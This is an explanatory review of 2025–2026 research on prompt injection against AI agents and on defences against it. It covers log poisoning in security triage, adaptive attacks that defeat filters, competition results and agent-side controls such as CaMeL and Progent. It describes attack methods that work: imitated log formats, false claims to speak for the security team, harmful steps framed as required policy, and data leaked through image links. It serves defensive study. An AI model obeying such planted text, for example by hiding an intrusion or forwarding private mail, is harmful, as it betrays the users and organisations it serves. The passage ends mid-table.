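*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested 48 combinations of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks: labelling a log entry as harmless or malicious, summarising it, and recommending a response. The planted text was in the malicious entries. An injection succeeded if the model labelled the entry harmless, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

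Without defences, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Telling the model which fields contained untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it further to 13.2%, and replacing that filter with a fixed set of answers the model could give reduced it to 11.8%.

Without defences, attacks succeeded on average 38% of the time against summaries and 21% against labels. A summary gives the model more freedom over what to mention. The most effective injected text imitated the log system's formatting and corrupted 96% of the summaries. The model rarely called the event harmless. It usually omitted the attack or made it sound minor, so a program that checked the summaries for an explicit "benign" verdict would have missed nearly all of these cases.

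The averages overstate how well the defences work, because two of the four kinds of injected text almost never worked and an attacker would soon stop using them. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, for example, changed no labels. False claims to speak for the security team changed 68% of labels without defences and 33% when the model could choose only from fixed answers. Text that imitated the log format still distorted 38% of summaries under the defence with the best average.

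All of these figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reading artificial logs. A real SIEM may shorten or rewrite a field and damage the planted text, or it may join fields in a way that helps the attacker. The test was also static, so nobody revised a failed attack. Such results also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that blunt orders would change 92% of labels without defences, but the real rate was zero.

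### Do newer models resist text hidden in logs?

Newer models generally seem to resist planted instructions better, but they differ widely. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that read cloud-computing logs and fix faults. Text planted in the logs looked like routine repair advice and contained a harmful command, which the test software intercepted before it could run. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the command in 86.2% of 160 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

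Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate at which they ran planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, which still ran them 30% of the time. This precaution is easy to add, and a triage assistant rarely needs to do more than report. But the test didn't measure whether the models judged alerts correctly. A model that never runs a planted command might still accept a false explanation in a log and close the alert.

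Log formatting also hid the attacks from commercial filters. Microsoft's filter flagged 1 of the 32 planted texts and Google's flagged none, although both detected the same texts outside the logs.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test that found much higher attack success rates than Pandey and Bhujang did. They tested three models in commercial use on 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of which contained attacks. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Some aimed to hide an intrusion and others to create false alarms, which could keep analysts busy while the real attack continued elsewhere. Attacks split across several entries succeeded 76.4% of the time, so a filter that examines one entry at a time is not enough. Filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output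 together stopped about 90% of the attacks, but left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

Canale provides the most recent evidence, from November 2026. Planted instructions almost never changed a verdict by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite or Gemini 4, but plausible excuses that were revised over several attempts made both models close more attack alerts.

Most of these studies give the planted text directly to the model. In a working SOC, the text first has to pass through the software that collects, trims and stores the logs. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes tests that follow attacker-controlled fields through a production SIEM to the agents that read from it. Security teams could test their own systems the same way by sending harmless marked text through each field and checking which pieces reach the model intact.

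## How well do models and filters resist prompt injection?

A filter may catch planted text before it reaches a model, or the model may ignore it. In several tests in 2026, the best models ignored more than 99% of planted instructions. Yet in 2025, researchers who could keep revising their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences they tried. Both results can be right because the attackers had very different amounts of time and information.

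### Training, marking and filtering

Some defences change the model itself. OpenAI, for example, trains models to rank instructions by their source. Other defences, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model on many documents that contain planted instructions, so that it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. This training is meant to make the model also ignore planted instructions unlike those it has seen.

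Marking changes the prompt without changing the model. Spotlighting adds special markers to show which text is trusted. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so a recruitment tool would receive the recruiter's question again after the CV. Marking is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows the markers, and Ye and colleagues found that models often treat text according to how it reads rather than how the software labels it.

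A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can check a web page before the main model reads it, or check the main model's answer or next action. Anthropic's "probes" scan tool results for planted instructions, and in some of its products a second classifier blocks dangerous actions. A classifier that checks actions can catch a harmful step even if the text that caused it looked innocent.

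A classifier that scans the open web has the same false-alarm problem as one that screens security alerts, because real attacks are rare in both settings. Familiar injections appear on about 8 web pages in every million, so a classifier that caught them all but wrongly flagged 1 page in 1,000 would produce about 125 false alarms for every real injection.

Some defences give the model a hidden test. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a document, and treats the document as an injection if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the tool output probably caused it, rather than the user's request.

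### Why fixed lists of attacks are misleading

In a static test, researchers run a fixed list of attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees which attempts fail and changes them. Static tests require fewer resources and are easier to repeat, but a defence can pass one just by recognising the attacks on the list. Many of the attacks were written for older models, so a newer model may resist them even without the defence.

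In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that revised their attacks after each result, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table gives the automated attack results for eight of the injection defences.

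| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

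In AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the static attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%.

Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required, for example because of an office policy. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, does little against this if the model treats the harmful action as part of the task. A classifier could hardly flag such text without also flagging a lot of ordinary office email.

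The test favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a classifier, could see its confidence score after each attempt. The rates also appear to count every test case in which the search eventually found a working attack, so they don't show how many attempts it took. But the human participants had much less information and still found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. At least one person succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

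Several of the researchers on the twelve-defence study work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one of the products they broke, Model Armor, is Google's. The team doesn't recommend abandoning classifiers, which are easy to add and stop some of the crude attacks that people most often plant on the web.

### A weaker attacker who still adapts

Few of a company's attackers are likely to have a research laboratory. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a more ordinary attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an injection worked. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the earlier attempts to write a new one, six times in all. The attacker also has to find one injection that works on several user requests.

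These were some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Success rate of the static attack | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Results on newer models were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard 4.6% of the time and DRIFT 9.0% of the time. Static tests can also be less informative on newer models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even an ineffective filter would have appeared to work well.

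The strictest filters, PIGuard and Protect AI, also removed harmless text that agents needed, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. Defences that restrict what an agent may do generally worked better, though some of these also considerably reduced the useful work agents did.

Vague requests made attacks easier. Ma and colleagues compared requests that state exactly what to do, such as changing an address to a given street, with requests that leave the action to a document, such as completing everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases with exact requests and 54.2% of cases with open-ended ones. Handing over a to-do list is one of the main reasons to have an agent, but an attacker can then add an item to the list, and the item doesn't need to look like an injection.

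### Does an output filter need to know the secret?

One defence had no recorded leaks in a long adaptive test. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*) put three secrets, including a database access code, into the system prompt of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second system, also running on Gemini, acted as the user and tried to extract them through direct injections. It wrote ten attacks per round and used the responses to plan the next ten.

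The researchers compared nine configurations, one of which had no defence. They scored each response from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for other parts of the system prompt. Five of the defences eventually allowed a leak that scored at least 0.9:

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
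| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A ranking of instructions written into the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

The last of these had leaked only a fragment of its instructions after 25 rounds, with a score of 0.05, so a company that stopped testing then would have thought it was nearly perfect.

The successful defence was an output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. Neither the filter alone nor the filter combined with all the other defences leaked anything in three runs each of 500 rounds. (Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.)

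This result is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring program check for almost the same thing. The filter blocks responses that contain the exact text of a secret, and the scoring program records a leak when it finds that text in a response. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, both would probably have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. In some of their tests, the attacker also learned about a secret from changes in what the chatbot refused to do, even though the secret never appeared in a response.

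This filter depends on knowing the secret in advance, so it suits passwords and access codes, which a developer can list. But a developer who can list a password can usually keep it out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues recommend, and then the filter has nothing to protect. Protecting an email assistant is harder, because nobody can list every confidential sentence in an inbox, and the user may have asked for one of them to be forwarded. A filter could look for recognisable formats such as card numbers, but it would miss a paragraph about a planned merger. It also can't catch an injection that makes an agent delete a file, pay the wrong person or leave an attack out of a summary, because there is no secret text to match.

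When the researchers removed the output filter in the same test and kept all the other defences, the worst score in 5,000 attacks was 0.10. A single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no response contained one. Defences that failed separately worked much better together, at least for 500 rounds. The study did not measure how many harmless requests the combination blocked, and several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

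Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which also contained all three. However, each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a worse attacker.

### What hundreds of people found

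*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened.

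That requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer met the other conditions in roughly half of those. The action can still do damage, such as making a company miss a contract deadline, even if the agent mentions the injection somewhere in its answer.

Other features of the competition pushed the rates up. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, which a real attacker would normally have to find out. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off. But the total includes attempts by beginners and people experimenting, which pulled the rates down. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an attack would succeed against a particular company.

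Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents using tools such as email, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

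Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 of these that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the model it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Because attacks can transfer between models, switching to a less popular one is poor protection.

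More capable models were not reliably more resistant to prompt injection. The study found only a weak relationship between a model's resistance and its score on a difficult science test, and that relationship could easily have been due to chance. The developer seemed to matter more, presumably because developers train their models differently.

### One model, five success rates

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 also show how much a success rate depends on the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the model's results on a benchmark of strong attacks from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. In late 2025, Anthropic tested the model as a browser agent against an automated attacker that combined known methods and had 100 attempts per scenario.

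| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

All five figures describe the same model. A buyer who compared one company's 0.5% with another's 8% could easily pick the less secure product.

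### What the developers report

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, usually published at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from summer 2026, gives separate results for coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using a browser. The table shows results with the models' reasoning turned on. The first figure in each cell is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

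| Setting and attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | None | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Probes | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | None | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Probes | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | None | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
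| Browser, 10 | Auto mode | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It greatly improved Opus 4.8's resistance to prompt injection in the browser, whereas probes alone improved it only slightly in computer use.

Opus 5 was a clear improvement in every setting. However, the coding test was only partly adaptive, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models, not Opus 5. The computer-use attacker practised directly on the test scenarios.

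Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones again weren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, which belongs to the company's most powerful line, and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.

The card also compares Claude with other companies' models, using 1,130 attacks that people wrote for 28 new scenarios. The attacks were selected because they worked on several models. This is a static test, although its attacks are recent and strong. Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards.

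A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Over 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic ran these tests on its competitors' models as well as its own, using a benchmark it helped build. The US and UK governments' AI testing institutes and other developers also helped build the benchmark, which makes the comparison more credible.

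OpenAI's own figures don't allow a direct check. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI also reports the share of attacks the model resists rather than the share that succeed.

Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model on this benchmark. On 1 September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the test so far. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

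### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{15} \approx 3.0\%$$

Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding may explain much of the gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would give 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps for other models.

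| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%. Over 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in the weak scenario, for an average of 2.1% across all 28. Extra attempts help only where the model has a weakness, and a second success in the same scenario doesn't count.

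The same pattern is clearer in the computer-use results. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread across about 9 scenarios.

The average can therefore mislead a company in either direction. The risk may be very low if the company's work resembles the 13 scenarios where no attack succeeded, but an attacker would succeed about once in every 13 attempts if it resembles the remaining scenario. The company needs to test its own tasks to find out which is closer.

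### Is browser injection nearly solved?

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on the zero in the table above. Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with auto mode on.

But zero successes in a test don't mean that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time is the solution to

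$$(1 - p)^{129} = 0.05$$

which is about 2.3%. The calculation uses the 129 scenarios and not the 1,290 attempts, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same perfect score 88% of the time. To rule out a rate that high with the usual 95% confidence, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a success.

Anthropic chose the scenarios so that the model would always see a high-quality attack, so an ordinary web page should be much less dangerous. A determined attacker who has studied auto mode could be more dangerous than anything in the test. The card describes attackers who refined their attacks against the model, but it doesn't state whether they also practised against auto mode.

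Some users also have less protection than the headline result suggests. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, but it doesn't always run in auto mode, and the card has no browser results for the probes alone. The card also doesn't give a rate for how often auto mode blocks something harmless, which was a serious problem with the strict filters that Ma and colleagues tested.

The main argument against calling prompt injection solved is that attackers adapt. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* predicted that people will always find new vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own earlier results are better evidence. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026 failed every time, even with 200 attempts. In the Opus 5 card's coding test, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 7%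 of the time. It seems more likely that the attacks had improved than that Opus 4.8 was worse at resisting them. Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks showed a similar jump, from 8.0% against Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to 31.5% against Opus 4.8 in May 2026, though the two figures come from different tests.

The progress still matters. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by more than 85% on the same browser test. Auto mode checks both text and actions, so an attacker has to get past two different kinds of defence. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of guardrails but did not test this combination.

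For someone who uses Opus 5 in auto mode to read ordinary web pages, the risk from crude planted text is probably very small. It is still unknown whether the system would resist a skilled attacker who wants a particular company's data. When Anthropic published the card, it was setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the live model for rewards. Several months of attempts by people who know how auto mode works would be much stronger evidence than another 129 scenarios.

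## What limits the damage when an injection succeeds?

Even the strongest models and filters may let some planted text through, so designers also limit what a model can do after obeying it. Ordinary software can check each action the model proposes and refuse any that the task doesn't need, and planted text can't override that software's rules. In tests, these controls stopped most harmful actions, but some also blocked a large share of ordinary work. The controls do little about false answers from the model.

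David C advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker could use the model's tools directly. An email assistant, for example, might be able to read a user's inbox, send and delete messages, and edit the calendar. In an example from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a spam email tells such an assistant to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. If the model obeys, the software around it determines whether the messages leave the inbox.

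### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. If the user only wants summaries, the operator can give the assistant permission to read email but not to send or delete it. An injected instruction to forward email then fails because the assistant cannot send anything. The user still gets the summaries but has to write any replies.

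One set of permissions rarely suits every task. An assistant needs to send email when the user asks it to update Alice, but the same permission is dangerous when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The software therefore has to narrow the assistant's access for each task.

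A stricter rule lowers a model's privileges to those of anyone whose text it processes. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so the assistant can't either once it has opened the stranger's message. It can still show the user a summary of the message.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a formal version of this rule. Their software records everyone whose text influenced a proposed action and looks up what each of them may do in the organisation's existing access system. If $I$ is the set of people who influenced the action and $P(u)$ is the set of actions that person $u$ may take, the assistant may take only the actions in

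$$\bigcap_{u \in I} P(u)$$

This is the set of actions that everyone in $I$ could take. Reading another person's text can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The idea resembles a rule K. J. Biba described in 1977 for protecting data from less trusted sources.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why the model can't enforce such a rule from the text alone. Two identical emails might ask for a payment, one from a manager who may authorise it and one from an attacker. A fixed rule based only on the text gives the same result for both, so the system either pays the attacker or refuses the manager. The software needs a reliable record of who wrote each email.

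Their guarantee holds only if that record includes everyone who influenced the model. It also doesn't ensure that the assistant will finish its task. If the user asks for a reply to a stranger, the software will block it, because the stranger has no right to send email from the user's account. The assistant can sometimes avoid the problem by acting before it reads the stranger's text, but it can hardly answer an email before reading it.

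### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An ordinary email assistant has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send messages.

Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, builds on this idea. It broadens the third ability to include changing anything, such as deleting a message. An agent should have no more than two of the three in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check does. Meta applies the rule to its example assistant in three ways:

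| What the designer restricts | What the assistant can still do | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read and answer email from trusted senders | The spam email never reaches the model |
| Private data | Read any email and send messages in a test environment | There are no real messages to steal |
| Outward actions | Read the whole inbox, and send messages to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The attacker is not a trusted recipient |

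For an email assistant, restricting outward actions looks like the most practical way to limit the damage. The assistant is of little use without private data, and a list of trusted senders fails if an attacker breaks into one of those senders' accounts.

Designers can easily overlook a way for data to leave the system. EchoLeak, for example, leaked data through the web address of an image, so even an assistant that cannot send messages may need limits on the links and images in its answers.

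An agent can also change its abilities partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first and then lose its outside connection before it opens company files. An instruction planted on a web page then can't make the agent send those files to the attacker, but it may still affect what the agent tells the user. Meta states that the rule does not cover such misinformation, hallucinations or other mistakes by the agent.

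### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they describe six ways to build more limited ones. The table shows how each would apply to an email assistant.

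| Design pattern | How the assistant works | What planted text in an email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of commands and never reads the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise email either |
| Plan then execute | It chooses all its steps before it reads any email | Change the content of a message it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get that one email misclassified |
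| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads email but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | It writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the email | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | It deletes the user's request before writing the answer, in case the user pasted in an injection | Influence the answer, if the email is among the search results |

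Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, a planted calendar entry can't add a second recipient or delete the inbox, but it can still change the schedule the boss receives.

Isolation has a similar limit when the assistant drafts a reply to an outsider. The reading model has no tools, but it may need private messages to write the reply. Planted text could make it covertly include some of that information in the draft, which the planning model would send without reading.

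### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, also records where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains CaMeL's parts. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's email, extracts the address and sends the report.
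2. A reading model without tools receives the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value, recording its sources and who may read it.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, a written policy checks the action, the values and their tags, and either allows or denies it.

If Bob's email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the planning model never receives the instruction. The injected text could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. The tags then show that the address came from an email and that the attacker is not among the report's permitted readers, so the policy can block the report from being sent.

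However, the policy has to check the right fields. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the recipient's address also comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label. The software still sends the message because the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. This rule stops an outsider from writing the message but not, by itself, from choosing who receives it.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. With CaMeL, the system used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker can sometimes learn private information indirectly, for example from whether the program stops with an error.

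### Rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a checkpoint between an agent and its tools without changing the agent. Rules name the permitted tools and the values the agent may give them, and the checkpoint blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, but ordinary software enforces them.

In the main example, the user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" says. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary in the user's workplace chat, so the agent now needs permission to read those messages and post in the chat.

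Progent uses a logic solver to compare the old and new rules. If the new rules allow anything that the old ones didn't, the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. In the paper's tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the agent obeys, the checkpoint blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent receives an error message and can still post the summary. The planted text might also persuade the rule-writing model to allow email, but that change would need approval.

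With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every change automatically. The rate fell to 0% when a person reviewed the rules. On the ASB benchmark, rules written by a model reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and rules written by people reduced it to 0%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

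The hand-written rules had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. If a rule mistakenly permits an attack, guaranteed enforcement of that rule is of little use.

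### When should the assistant ask first?

An email assistant could ask the user to confirm before it sends, moves or deletes anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a small burden on a desktop computer, where the user can read the draft, and a greater one over a voice interface. They warn against skipping confirmation for messages to the user's coworkers. This exemption may keep data inside the company, but planted text could still make the assistant ask a coworker to ignore a security alert.

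Approval works better alongside fixed rules than in place of them. If a reviewer wrongly approved one harmful request in ten, an attacker whose planted text caused 20 separate requests would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Software can prevent such repeated attempts by refusing requests after the first one or two.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated human approval alone and combined with strict rules. With approval alone, a fully compromised model that could keep requesting approval eventually took a severe action in every case. Limiting it to one request per task reduced this to 17% of cases. When strict rules were already in place, requiring approval for the most dangerous actions added no protection, because the rules had blocked them all. Requiring approval for milder actions after the assistant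 had read untrusted text reduced the remaining harm by about 62%. These figures depend on assumptions about how carefully people review requests.

Blocked actions are also useful evidence of an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the log shows an email assistant trying to forward messages without permission, the security team may find the planted email before the attacker writes one that works.

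### How much work do these controls prevent?

AgentDojo probably understates how much these controls interfere with an agent's work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built 60 longer tasks that all require the agent to do this and to follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying.

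The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. DRIFT makes a plan at the start and uses a model to judge later departures from it.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 33% | 13% | 0% |

CaMeL failed every task because it writes its program before it reads any outside text. Progent's rules often omitted tools that the agent needed later, and these omissions accumulated over long tasks.

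These are old models, and the test is as one-sided as AgentDojo because every task needs a new plan. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas a real assistant could ask for another permission or a one-time code. An office whose requests mostly resemble "send today's schedule to my boss" should lose far less work than one that asks its assistant to "deal with my inbox".

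Ma and colleagues found smaller losses on AgentDojo, where Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports worse results from October for agents that work through a command line. An adapted version of Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Neither it nor a control modelled on CaMeL measurably improved security. The results apply only to these adaptations, but they are a reason not to assume that a control will work equally well everywhere. A single command-line tool can read, delete and send files, so limiting which tools an agent may use does little there. The rules have to distinguish safe commands from harmful ones, which is much harder.

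### Do the controls hold when attackers adapt?

The best evidence that they might comes from small tests. In June 2026, LaunchSafe Research, which is developing its own tools of this kind, tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and reported the results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The researchers used three groups of AgentDojo tasks and ran the whole test three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get the model writing Progent's rules to allow it.

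| Tasks | Attack success without Progent | Standard attack with Progent | Adaptive attack with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
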